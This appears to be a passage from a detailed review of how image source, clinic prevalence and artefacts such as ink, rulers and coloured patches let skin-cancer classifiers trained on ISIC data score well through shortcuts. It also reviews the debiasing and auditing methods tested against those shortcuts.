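The public files for the challenges omit the clinic too. The 2019 file gives age, sex, body location and a code for the lesion, and the 2020 file adds a code for the patient. To recover the origin of the HAM10000 images, Owkin had to match the 2019 images to that collection's original file, which records the series. A researcher who downloads only the challenge data cannot split the images by hospital.

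A network can identify an image's source more easily, because the source leaves traces in the image. Mou and colleagues note that in the 2019 set the HAM10000 images measure 600 by 450 pixels and the Barcelona ones 1,024 by 1,024, while those from Sloan Kettering vary. Networks usually need images of one size. Their program cropped each picture to a square and reduced it to 256 pixels a side, which shrinks a Barcelona image by a factor of four and a HAM10000 image by a factor of about 1.8, so fine detail can come out differently in the two. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, an entry in the 2019 challenge, also lists the different resolutions and preparation methods among the things competitors had to take into account.

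*Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary for such data, modelled on the label on packaged food. The label for SLICE-3D answers about 60 questions on how the clinics collected and labelled the images and which uses are risky. According to the label, the set has no record of skin tone, rare cancers are missing, and hidden proxies for the diagnosis may exist. The 2020 set has a similar label. To fill in the SLICE-3D label, Li and colleagues had to write to the curators as well as read the published description, and they point out that the necessary records may not exist for other datasets.

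## What a classifier could score by recognising the source alone

A program that recognised only which collection an image came from would still detect melanoma far better than chance on pooled ISIC images, because the proportion of melanomas differs so much between the archive's sources. The published counts are enough to calculate how well it would do.

### Ten sources and their melanoma shares

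*Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* gives the number of images and the melanoma share for each of its ten groups of ISIC images. Its text mentions about 70,000 images, but the groups add up to 62,258. The first three columns below reproduce its figures, and the other three are calculated from them.

| Source | Images | Melanoma share | Melanomas (approx.) | Other images (approx.) | Share of all other images that one of its melanomas outscores |
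|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona 1 | 7,063 | 40.4% | 2,853 | 4,210 | 96% |
| New York 3 | 3,186 | 20.8% | 663 | 2,523 | 90% |
| New York 2 | 1,814 | 14.6% | 265 | 1,549 | 87% |
| Vienna 1 | 7,818 | 14.2% | 1,110 | 6,708 | 80% |
| Sydney | 1,884 | 7.1% | 134 | 1,750 | 72% |
| Barcelona 2 | 7,311 | 2.4% | 175 | 7,136 | 64% |
| New York 1 | 11,108 | 1.9% | 211 | 10,897 | 48% |
| Vienna 2 | 4,374 | 0.9% | 39 | 4,335 | 35% |
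| Queensland | 8,449 | 0.1% | 8 | 8,441 | 24% |
| Massachusetts | 9,251 | 0.0% | 0 | 9,251 | – |

The share of melanomas depends more on how people selected the images than on the city. It is 40.4% in Barcelona's set of often difficult cases, but 2.4% in a Barcelona set made up mainly of monitored moles. Vienna's shares are 14.2% and 0.9%, and New York's range from 1.9% to 20.8%.

Researchers' filters also change the proportion of melanomas in a source. Barcelona 1 has exactly as many images as there are nevi and melanomas in the public part of BCN20000 (4,206 and 2,857), so it evidently leaves out every other diagnosis. Melanomas make up 23% of all 12,413 public images in that collection. Leaving out the other diagnoses, more than half of which are basal cell carcinomas, raised that share to 40% without any change at the hospital.

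Five of the ten sources (New York 1, Queensland, Barcelona 2, Vienna 2 and Sydney) make up the 2020 challenge's training set. Their melanoma shares are all low, from 0.1% to 7.1%, but Sydney's is about 70 times Queensland's.

### Scoring every image by its source

Suppose a classifier gives each image a score equal to the proportion of melanomas among the images from its source. An image from Barcelona 1 scores 0.404 whether it shows a melanoma or a mole, and an image from Queensland scores 0.001.

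Sydney's 134 melanomas, for example, each score 0.071. Five sources have lower melanoma shares, so their 40,060 images of other lesions all score lower. Sydney's own 1,750 images of other lesions tie with its melanomas, and because a tie counts as half a win, they add 875. Each Sydney melanoma therefore gets 40,935 wins against the 56,800 images of other lesions in the pool, or 72%, the figure in the last column.

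The AUC is the average of that column, weighted by the number of melanomas in each source:

AUC = Σ *M*ₛ · (*L*ₛ + ½*B*ₛ) / (*M* · *B*), summed over the sources *s*,

where *M*ₛ and *B*ₛ are the melanomas and other images in a source, *L*ₛ is the number of other images in sources with a lower share, and *M* and *B* are the totals. The result is 0.877. Just over half of all the melanomas come from Barcelona 1, where the figure is 96%, so that one source does much of the work.

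A classifier that flagged every image from the four sources where melanomas make up more than 10% of images would catch 90% of the melanomas and correctly leave 74% of the other lesions unflagged. Within any one source, it would do no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5.

The ten-source pool is one research group's selection. The same arithmetic works for the challenge sets that most people download, using the class counts for the 2019 set and treating its 2,903 leftover images as a single New York source:

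| Pool | Images | Melanomas (approx.) | AUC from the source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 training set, three sources | 25,331 | 4,522 | 0.60 |
| 2020 training set, five sources | 33,126 | 567 | 0.72 |
| Both sets merged, eight sources | 58,457 | 5,089 | 0.80 |
| All ten sources | 62,258 | 5,458 | 0.88 |
| All ten, when only the six places are recognisable | 62,258 | 5,458 | 0.75 |

Rotemberg and colleagues count 584 melanomas in the 2020 set. The count here is 567 because it is calculated from published shares that have only three decimals. The difference would change the AUC by about 0.01 at most.

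The merged row is the worrying one, because merging puts melanoma-rich sources next to melanoma-poor ones, and a classifier that recognises only the source then scores higher than it does on either set separately. The contrast between sources is even stronger in the ten-source pool, which also contains 9,251 images from Massachusetts with no melanomas and drops many of the other diagnoses from Barcelona and Vienna.

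In the last row, a hypothetical program can tell Barcelona from Vienna but cannot tell the two Barcelona collections apart, and its AUC falls to 0.75. Most of the difference comes from recognising which batch an image belongs to within a city, which the change of camera between Barcelona's two collections would make easier.

A pooled AUC is also a poor measure of how well a program distinguishes lesions. In the ten-source pool, only 8% of the possible pairs of one melanoma and one non-melanoma image come from the same source. If a program ranked images by source first and then sorted them perfectly within each source, its AUC would rise only from 0.88 to 0.92. A program that sensibly combined evidence from the source and the lesion's appearance could do better, but two programs with similar pooled AUCs can still differ greatly in how well they tell a melanoma from a mole at one clinic.

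### Whether networks use the source

The calculation shows that a network could reach an AUC of 0.88 on the pooled data by recognising the source alone, if it can identify the source from the image. It does not show that any particular network does this. Subtracting 0.88 from a published AUC does not measure skill at recognising melanoma, because a network could reach 0.95 from the lesions alone.

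The clearest experiment on whether networks use an image's source was done with chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool. But the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

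These figures are suggestive, but the hospitals differed in many ways besides prevalence. So Zech and colleagues built five training pools that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals. Each pool had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
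| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, and the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance. The rise in the middle column is much more certain, and it is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the total number of pneumonia cases and the number of images from each hospital stayed the same.

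The gaps between sources in the archive are similar in size to those in Zech's unequal pools. Barcelona 1 has 17 times the melanoma share of Barcelona 2, and the milder of Zech's pools had a ninefold gap. Networks trained on pooled skin images are therefore likely to behave as Zech's did, as long as they can recognise the source.

### Can a network recognise the source of an image?

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished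 images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The team discovered only afterwards that the two used machines from different manufacturers.

Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, divided images of melanomas and nevi from HAM10000, Barcelona and Memorial Sloan Kettering into 11 groups by collection, patient age and body location. The reference group was 4,699 HAM10000 images of lesions on the torso or limbs of patients over 30. The matching groups had 4,639 images from Barcelona and 1,847 from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

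They first compared simple properties of the pictures (brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and blur) in 450 melanomas and 450 nevi from each collection. These properties differed clearly between collections but, to the team's surprise, not much between melanomas and nevi.

The team then measured the distance between groups in two ways, by comparing the images' pixels and by comparing the features that a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs extracts from them. They repeated both measurements 30 times on random samples of 250 images, and measured melanomas and nevi separately so that a difference in prevalence could not be mistaken for a difference in appearance. Both measures clearly separated HAM10000 from the other two collections, and Barcelona was further from it than New York was.

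Fogelberg and colleagues also trained a network to tell the reference group from each of the others. As a control, they tested whether it could separate two samples of the reference group, and it did poorly, as it should. It did much better at telling the Barcelona and New York groups from the reference group. The researchers treat this test with caution because duplicate images in the archive can end up in both the training and test sets, and because they used only 100 images from each group. The results correlated with the two distance measures, but the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 in absolute value, weaker than the "strong" relationship they describe.

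Fogelberg and colleagues call the difference between collections a technical shift, meaning cameras and lighting, which is probably too narrow. When images are matched for diagnosis, age and body location, the Queensland patients still have sun-damaged skin and the Barcelona collection still contains difficult referrals. A network could use either to recognise the source, and for a site-level confound it does not matter much which one it uses.

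Tissue slides allow a more precise test of what a trained model stores. In a linear probe, researchers freeze a model and fit a linear classifier to its features. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) used one to predict each slide's source from the features of four general-purpose pathology models on four datasets. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 99.99%, where guessing would give 33% or 50%. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses an even simpler probe, which assigns an image to a medical centre based on the three images with the most similar features. These findings don't carry over directly to dermoscopy, because laboratories leave their own marks on slides when they prepare them. The 2026 study's own language-based method reduced the source information in the features, lowering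 the probe's accuracy to between 3 and 14 percentage points above guessing.

### What happens when a network changes source

Fogelberg and colleagues also trained a melanoma classifier on the reference group and tested it on the others, with and without domain adaptation, in which the training data include unlabelled images from the new source. Their version adds a second branch that is trained to predict an image's source, while the rest of the network learns features that make this prediction fail. Domain adaptation improved the AUC in eight of the ten other groups, all except the patients aged 30 or under in HAM10000 and in New York.

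The same group's follow-up, *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, gives the AUCs for eight adaptation methods. Some of the groups, with melanoma against nevus as the task:

| Test group (patients over 30) | AUC without adaptation | Best AUC of the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, palms and soles | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| HAM10000, head and neck | 0.74 | 0.87 |
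| Barcelona, torso and limbs | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| New York, torso and limbs | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The network had trained only on lesions of the torso and limbs. It performed better on lesions from other parts of the body in the same collection than on torso and limb lesions in another collection, and on the New York images it did no better than guessing. The HAM10000 test groups are small, at about 220 images each, but the difference between the results on them and on the New York images is too large for sample size to explain.

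This failure differs from the one in the Zech experiment. The network was trained on a single collection, so it could not have learned to associate Barcelona with melanoma. It could have learned differences between Vienna and Queensland, whose images HAM10000 combines. It failed because the new images looked different, or because the patients and the selection of cases differed. Adaptation recovered part of the loss using images without diagnoses, so appearance must explain some of it. For younger New York patients, none of the eight methods raised the AUC from its initial 0.60.

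### MONET and the concepts that go with malignancy

MONET, a model from the University of Washington and Stanford, offers one way to find out what a network recognised when it identified an image's source. It scores how well a picture matches a term a doctor might use, such as "ulcer" or "asymmetrical". According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, the developers trained it on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical articles and textbooks, so that a picture and its description have similar representations. MONET can therefore score a new concept without hand-labelled examples.

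*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes using MONET to check which concepts occur with benign lesions and which with malignant ones in more than 70,000 dermoscopic images from ISIC. It reports that these associations differ between the archive's data sources. A classifier that learned such an association at one clinic could therefore be wrong at another, even if it recognised the concept correctly.

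Some of the concepts have nothing to do with the lesion. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) gives the example of orange stickers, which appear mostly in pictures of benign lesions. Chanwoo Kim, the lead author, suggests that doctors often used them with children. That fits the images of Massachusetts schoolchildren, which include coloured patches but no melanomas.

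The audit examined the images and did not test whether classifiers rely on the stickers. It also depends on MONET's scores, which dermatologists checked but which will contain some errors. Its advantage is scale, since few people would label 70,000 images by hand to look for such problems. ISIC now includes MONET scores with every image in its MILK10k collection. The scores cover seven groups of concepts, two of which, dermoscopy liquid and pen or other skin markings, describe how the picture was taken.

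## Rulers, ink and coloured patches that predict the diagnosis

Some features that reveal an image's source are easy to see, such as coloured patches, rulers and surgical ink. These are artefacts, which come from how the picture was taken and are not part of the skin. Researchers can label, add or cover them, then measure how a classifier's scores change.

### Patches beside children's moles

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images from the archive in *Interpretations are Useful*. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. The 9,251 images from SONIC, a study of schoolchildren, would make up 48% of the benign images, which would account for that proportion if nearly every SONIC image has a patch. A program that detected only the patch would have an AUC of about 0.75, because it would rank every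 melanoma above the benign images with a patch and equal to those without one.

Rieger and colleagues wanted to keep the patch images in training but stop the network from using the patches. They first divided each image into regions of similar colour and picked out those whose colour was far from that of light skin. During training they used a technique called contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the part that comes from everything else. They then trained the network to minimise

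classification error + λ · Σ |contribution of the patch − 0|,

where λ sets how heavily a reliance on patches counts. They call the method CDEP.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, without patches | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Standard, no patch images in training | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

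The gains over standard training are real but small, at 0.02 in AUC. The network in the middle row never had a patch in its training data, so it could not have learned that patches mean "benign", yet it still did much better on the full test than on the images without patches. The patch images must be easy for some other reason, probably because children's moles are plain. Most of the standard network's gap between 0.87 and 0.93 is therefore not due to the shortcut.

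The test also cannot measure how often a patch would make a network miss a melanoma, which is the case that matters most, because the archive has no melanoma with a patch beside it. It can detect the opposite error, in which the network treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer and raises false alarms on ordinary moles.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) looks for that error by reporting accuracy separately for cancers, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. CDEP did worse than expected in these experiments, perhaps because the experiments used a different network and measure. Other methods that were given the patch locations did improve results. But patches are only one of the misleading features in these images, and a network that ignores them can still recognise a SONIC picture by its camera or by the child's skin.

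### Surgical ink and scale bars

Ink and rulers, by contrast, are usually associated with melanoma. Surgeons mark a lesion before they cut it out, and clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026) points out.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They photographed 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink. They used a commercial classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

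| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Since the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the 41 extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier associated ink with melanoma because ink was common in the melanoma images it was trained on, but those images are not public, so this is uncertain. The classifier also did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, which had no ink to remove. Cropping enlarges the lesion in the frame and cuts away the skin around it, so something other than ink in the surroundings was probably raising the scores too.

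The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which went from 84.1% to 45.8%. Ink evidently raised the scores of most lesions together, so their ranking changed little but many more benign lesions scored above the threshold for melanoma. Raising the threshold could recover much of the lost specificity in a clinic that inked every lesion, but not in one that inked only some, because the same threshold would apply to inked and uninked lesions with different score distributions.

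Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how the small rulers that some dermatoscopes print across the picture affect a classifier, Moleanalyzer-pro. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, making six altered sets to compare with the originals. Without a scale bar, the classifier wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles. With four of the six bars, it wrongly flagged between 60 and 107. None of the six bars changed its sensitivity significantly.

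Only two of the scale bars significantly reduced the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. The second is close to guessing, and changing the decision threshold would not fix it. The bar comes with a clinic's equipment, so two clinics with identical patients could get very different numbers of false alarms from the same program.

### Classifiers trained with the lesion hidden

Winkler's experiments changed one artefact at a time. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, instead removed the lesion from the images. If a network can still separate melanomas from benign lesions, it must be using something other than the lesion.

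They used 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They made three altered versions of each image. The first blacked out the lesion but left its outline. The second covered the lesion with a black rectangle to hide the outline too. The third enlarged the rectangle to about 70% of the picture to hide the lesion's size. They trained and tested a new network on each version, and repeated this ten times.

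Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, then repeated the experiment with a further change. They replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The AUCs for both experiments are:

| What the images show | ISIC, real background | ISIC, uniform background | Atlas, real background | Atlas, uniform background |
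|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The networks in the Atlas columns had trained only on ISIC images.

With 70% of the image covered, the network still had an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.5 on entirely blank images. Bissoto and colleagues found the 0.711 shocking and compared it with the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had scored on 100 ISIC images. The blank-image score is a better baseline, because the dermatologists judged different pictures.

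The uniform background helps to explain the 0.711. The only things that vary in those images are the position of the large rectangle and, for the biggest lesions, its size, because the rectangle was enlarged when 70% was not enough to cover them. Position and size alone gave 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. The skin and artefacts at the edges of the picture accounted for the rest of the 0.711. Some of that information may be legitimate, since sun-damaged skin is a sign of higher risk. But lesion size in the frame is a poor clue, because it depends on the magnification of the clinic's camera.

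The lesion's outline barely improved on the rectangle on the ISIC images (0.773 against 0.771). In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) similarly found that masks that kept the lesion's shape gave no advantage over images without clinically useful information.

In the 2019 experiments, Bissoto and colleagues also gave the network maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules, alongside the full image. The AUC did not rise. A network given only the maps did worse than the networks given only the skin around a hidden lesion.

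### Seven artefacts and the first trap sets

To find out which artefacts the networks were using, Bissoto and colleagues in 2020 labelled all 3,466 images by hand for seven of them: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The artefacts' correlations with malignancy were modest. The team suggested that a network may add up many weak clues, that the most important clues may be subtle differences in equipment that people cannot notice, or both.

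A rare artefact can also predict melanoma strongly even if its correlation with melanoma is modest. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that 260 images in the 2019 ISIC training set show a ruler and that the correlation between rulers and melanoma is 0.18. If that figure covers all 25,331 images, about 85% of the ruler images must be melanomas, compared with 18% of the whole set. The correlation is low only because nearly all melanoma images show no ruler. A network gains little overall from learning about rulers, since they appear in only 1% of images, but in those images the ruler nearly determines the diagnosis.

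Networks can detect the artefacts. Bissoto's team trained one to recognise each of the seven, and the AUCs ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. The patch detector still reached 0.979 with 90% of the image covered.

Bissoto and colleagues then tested whether a network could unlearn the artefacts. A network can score well on an ordinary test set by using shortcuts, so they built "trap sets", dividing the images so that an artefact was associated with malignancy in the training set and with benignity in the test set, or the reverse. A network that relies on rulers does well in training and then fails on the test set.

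They did the unlearning with a published method, Learning Not to Learn, which is much like the one Fogelberg's group later used to hide an image's source. After ordinary training, they added seven branches to the network, one per artefact, and reversed the sign of the branches' training signal before passing it back to the shared layers.

The results for the same small network, ResNet-18, with and without unlearning were:

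| Test | Standard AUC | AUC after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Trap set | 0.447 | 0.514 |
| Atlas, dermoscopic images | 0.722 | 0.760 |
| Atlas, ordinary close-up photographs | 0.658 | 0.682 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the network ranked more pairs of malignant and benign lesions wrongly than correctly, as it would if it relied on the links between artefacts and diagnosis that it had learned in training. Unlearning raised the AUC to chance level. Replacing the background with the average image did better on the trap set (0.624) but slightly worse on the Atlas (0.705). The team also tried the larger 2019 ISIC set and different network designs without improvement, and concluded that the methods of the time were not ready.

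### GroupDRO and the adjustable traps of 2022

Two years later, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, had more success with a different kind of training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) divides the training images into groups and minimises the error in whichever group is currently doing worst. The loss is a number that grows as the network's score moves away from the correct answer. Instead of its average over all images, GroupDRO minimises

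max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

Suppose a training set has 450 melanomas with a ruler, 50 melanomas without one, 450 moles without one and 50 moles with one. A network that uses only the ruler is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 images, or 10%. A network that uses the lesion instead might be wrong for 20% of the images in each of the four groups. Standard training minimises the average error, so it favours the network that uses the ruler. That network is wrong for every melanoma without a ruler, so GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst group, favours the one that uses the lesion.

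The method requires group labels. Bissoto and colleagues used the seven artefacts, which can occur in 128 combinations, or 256 with the diagnosis. More than 90 of these groups contained images. Nobody had labelled the artefacts in the 2019 ISIC images, so the team trained detectors on the hand-labelled 2020 images and applied them to the 2019 set. They trained on 12,360 images and tested on 6,182.

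They also made the trap adjustable, from a random split to full strength. The correlation between rulers and melanoma in the training set was 0.14 with a random split and 0.35 at full strength, where it reversed to −0.34 in the test set. The reversal did not work for every artefact. Even at full strength, patches were associated with benign lesions in both sets, so this method could not detect a network that relied on them.

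At full strength, standard training reached an AUC of 0.58 and GroupDRO 0.68. The team then changed only the test images, replacing everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. This raised GroupDRO to 0.74, but it also raised the standard network above 0.72 without retraining. Most of the improvement therefore came from hiding the artefacts at test time. The standard network had learned something useful about lesions, but the artefacts had been overriding it.

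Results were mixed on four test sets from outside ISIC: PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), the dermoscopic and close-up halves of the Atlas, and PAD-UFES-20 (531 smartphone photographs). GroupDRO alone helped on PH2, and on the Atlas close-ups when the training set was strongly biased, but not on the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Adding the noise step helped on PAD-UFES-20 and lowered the AUC on the other three. Bissoto and colleagues count improvements on three of the four sets, but they use whichever version of the method did better on each set.

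They explain that PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both among the seven artefacts in training, while the Atlas has a different style of ruler and few dark corners. The networks had apparently learned to ignore particular artefacts without learning to rely more on the lesion. If so, the training would give little protection at a clinic with a new kind of ruler. Ink, at least, is worth removing, since it particularly harmed the leading algorithms in the 2019 ISIC challenge.

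### Unlearning ink, rulers and the camera

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, thought the 2020 attempt might have failed because it tried to remove seven artefacts at once, with branches that could interfere with each other. They tested one branch at a time and compared Learning Not to Learn, Turning a Blind Eye and a hybrid of the two. Turning a Blind Eye trains the shared layers until the branch's guesses about the artefact are spread evenly over the possible answers.

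They could not obtain Winkler's commercial classifier, so they built their own biased one. From 35,574 images of the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges, they removed the benign lesions with ink and added 20 altered copies of each melanoma with ink. They did the same for rulers, with 18 copies of each melanoma that had one. Then they tested on Winkler's 130 lesions, with the original ink or with digitally added rulers. Every version of the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the pictures without ink or rulers.

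| Training | AUC, lesions with ink | AUC, lesions with rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.949 | 0.958 |

All three methods helped, though none brought the AUC back to the level of the plain pictures, and the best method for ink was the worst for rulers. The experiment shows that unlearning can weaken a bias that researchers have deliberately added and labelled. It gives little evidence of how much ink and rulers harm a network trained on the archive as it is.

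Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei then applied the same methods to differences between cameras, which are closer to the problem of differences between source clinics. The challenge files do not record which instrument took each image, but ISIC told the researchers that image dimensions are a good proxy. Eight sizes covered 98% of their training images. They trained five types of network to unlearn the size category and tested each on five outside datasets, giving 25 comparisons with standard training for each method. Turning a Blind Eye had a higher published AUC than standard training in 18 of the 25, the hybrid in 16, and Learning Not to Learn in 10.

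The gains were sometimes large. With the ResNeXt-101 network, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on close-up photographs from the Asan hospital dataset, but with ResNet-101 it lowered the AUC on all five test sets. Three of the five sets contain ordinary photographs, which a dermoscopic classifier would not normally receive, and a fourth comes from the ISIC archive. Only the Atlas's dermoscopic set has dermoscopic images from outside the archive. On these images, the three methods beat standard training in only 4 of 15 comparisons.

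The team found that unlearning ink or rulers as well as the instrument was never better overall than unlearning the instrument alone. This suggests that the instrument matters more on outside data than the two most visible artefacts.

### The DeGrave audit

All of these experiments test features that the researchers suspected in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, instead used an image generator to find features that a classifier might be using. They audited five classifiers: two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection); an early version of the academic ModelDerm; DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier; and a classifier built like the winner of the 2020 ISIC challenge. DeepDerm and the challenge classifier had trained on ISIC images.

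For each classifier, the team trained a generator to make two realistic versions of a real picture, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. The generator learned to change only what affected the score. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version had been classified as malignant. They described in their own words every difference they noticed, so the audit could find features nobody had thought to list.

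All five classifiers responded to features that doctors use, most often the darkness of the lesion. Other features had no clear medical meaning. Hair usually made the classifiers rate a dermoscopic image as more benign, and the texture of the surrounding skin affected two of them. For the challenge classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs. This classifier also responded to darker images and cooler colours. Lead author Alex DeGrave said that pink skin could result from lighting or colour balance, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024).

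The team checked the pink tint separately, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 ISIC images and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, by as much as 0.17, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. Lighting that tints images pink could therefore shift the two classifiers' scores in opposite directions.

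Colour probably links the source clinic to the diagnosis, since Fogelberg's group found that colour differed more between collections than between melanomas and moles. A classifier that responds to tint therefore responds mostly to where the picture came from. DeGrave and colleagues did not test this link, but they attribute the dependence on lighting to differences in how people took or processed the pictures.

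The team acknowledges that the audit has limits. The generator can change skin tone and lighting together, so the pairs cannot separate a bias against dark skin from a sensitivity to exposure. How often a feature appears in the pairs does not measure how strongly it affects the score. The dermatologists could report only what they could see and describe, and rare features such as patches hardly come up. Such an audit can therefore find an unlisted shortcut but cannot show that a classifier has none. The peer-reviewed version appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

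### Work from 2026: better labels and tests of the audits

Unlearning and GroupDRO both depend on artefact labels, and for the 2019 ISIC images Bissoto's team had only labels predicted by their detectors. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, annotated hair, dark corners, ink and rulers in that set. They marked the ink and dark corners by hand, and used a network to annotate hair and rulers before correcting its mistakes. Labels like these would let researchers repeat the 2022 experiment with fewer errors in the groups.

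*ICON decomposition* addresses a different weakness: nobody knows the right answer against which to check an audit of how much a network depends on an artefact. It inserts two artificial artefacts, a microscope effect and a timestamp, into the 2019 images. Some networks were trained on images where the microscope effect was correlated with a diagnosis to a controlled degree, and one was trained without the effect. That network cannot have learned to use it, so an audit that assigns the effect any importance in that network is wrong. An audit should also report more reliance as the correlation in the training data gets stronger.

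Artefact labels can be correct but too coarse. According to *CAMEO*, the shape of the dark ring around a dermoscopic image differs between devices, and so between clinics, which means it can reveal an image's source. *CAMEO* proposes editing the skin around the lesion in the training images and leaving the lesion unchanged. The labels that Bissoto's team used for GroupDRO record only whether an image has dark corners. If two clinics' images both have dark corners but in different shapes, they fall into the same group, and training that balances the groups does not discourage the network from using the shape.

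## Doubtful diagnoses that are left out of the data

The experiments on ink, rulers and patches treated each lesion's diagnosis as known, but some lesions have no firm diagnosis because the pathologist could not decide between a mole and an early melanoma. The curators of the ISIC collections mostly removed these lesions or counted them as benign. A classifier's published accuracy therefore applies mainly to lesions that experts found clear, and the standard for a clear diagnosis differed between sources.

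### Four kinds of reference diagnosis

Tschandl and colleagues set rules for each of HAM10000's four kinds of reference diagnosis, and later ISIC collections use much the same kinds.

- **Pathology.** Tschandl and colleagues compared each image with the pathologist's diagnosis of the removed tissue. If the two seemed incompatible, they looked for a mix-up of samples, reread the report and re-examined the slide if necessary.
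- **Confocal microscopy.** In HAM10000 this confirms only some benign keratoses on the face. Most of them come from a Vienna study that also followed the lesions for a year.
- **Follow-up.** A mole counts as benign if it did not change over three visits or a year and a half. One dermatologist, Harald Kittler, judged whether it had changed. The method covers only moles, because dermatologists do not usually monitor other benign growths.
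- **Expert agreement.** Tschandl and Kittler each had to give the same unequivocal benign diagnosis independently. They used this for typical lesions, which doctors had mostly photographed for teaching.

In these collections, a melanoma label requires pathology, and the other three confirmation methods produce only benign labels. The confirmation method is also linked to how hard a lesion is to diagnose, since a lesion confirmed by expert agreement is one that two experts found easy.

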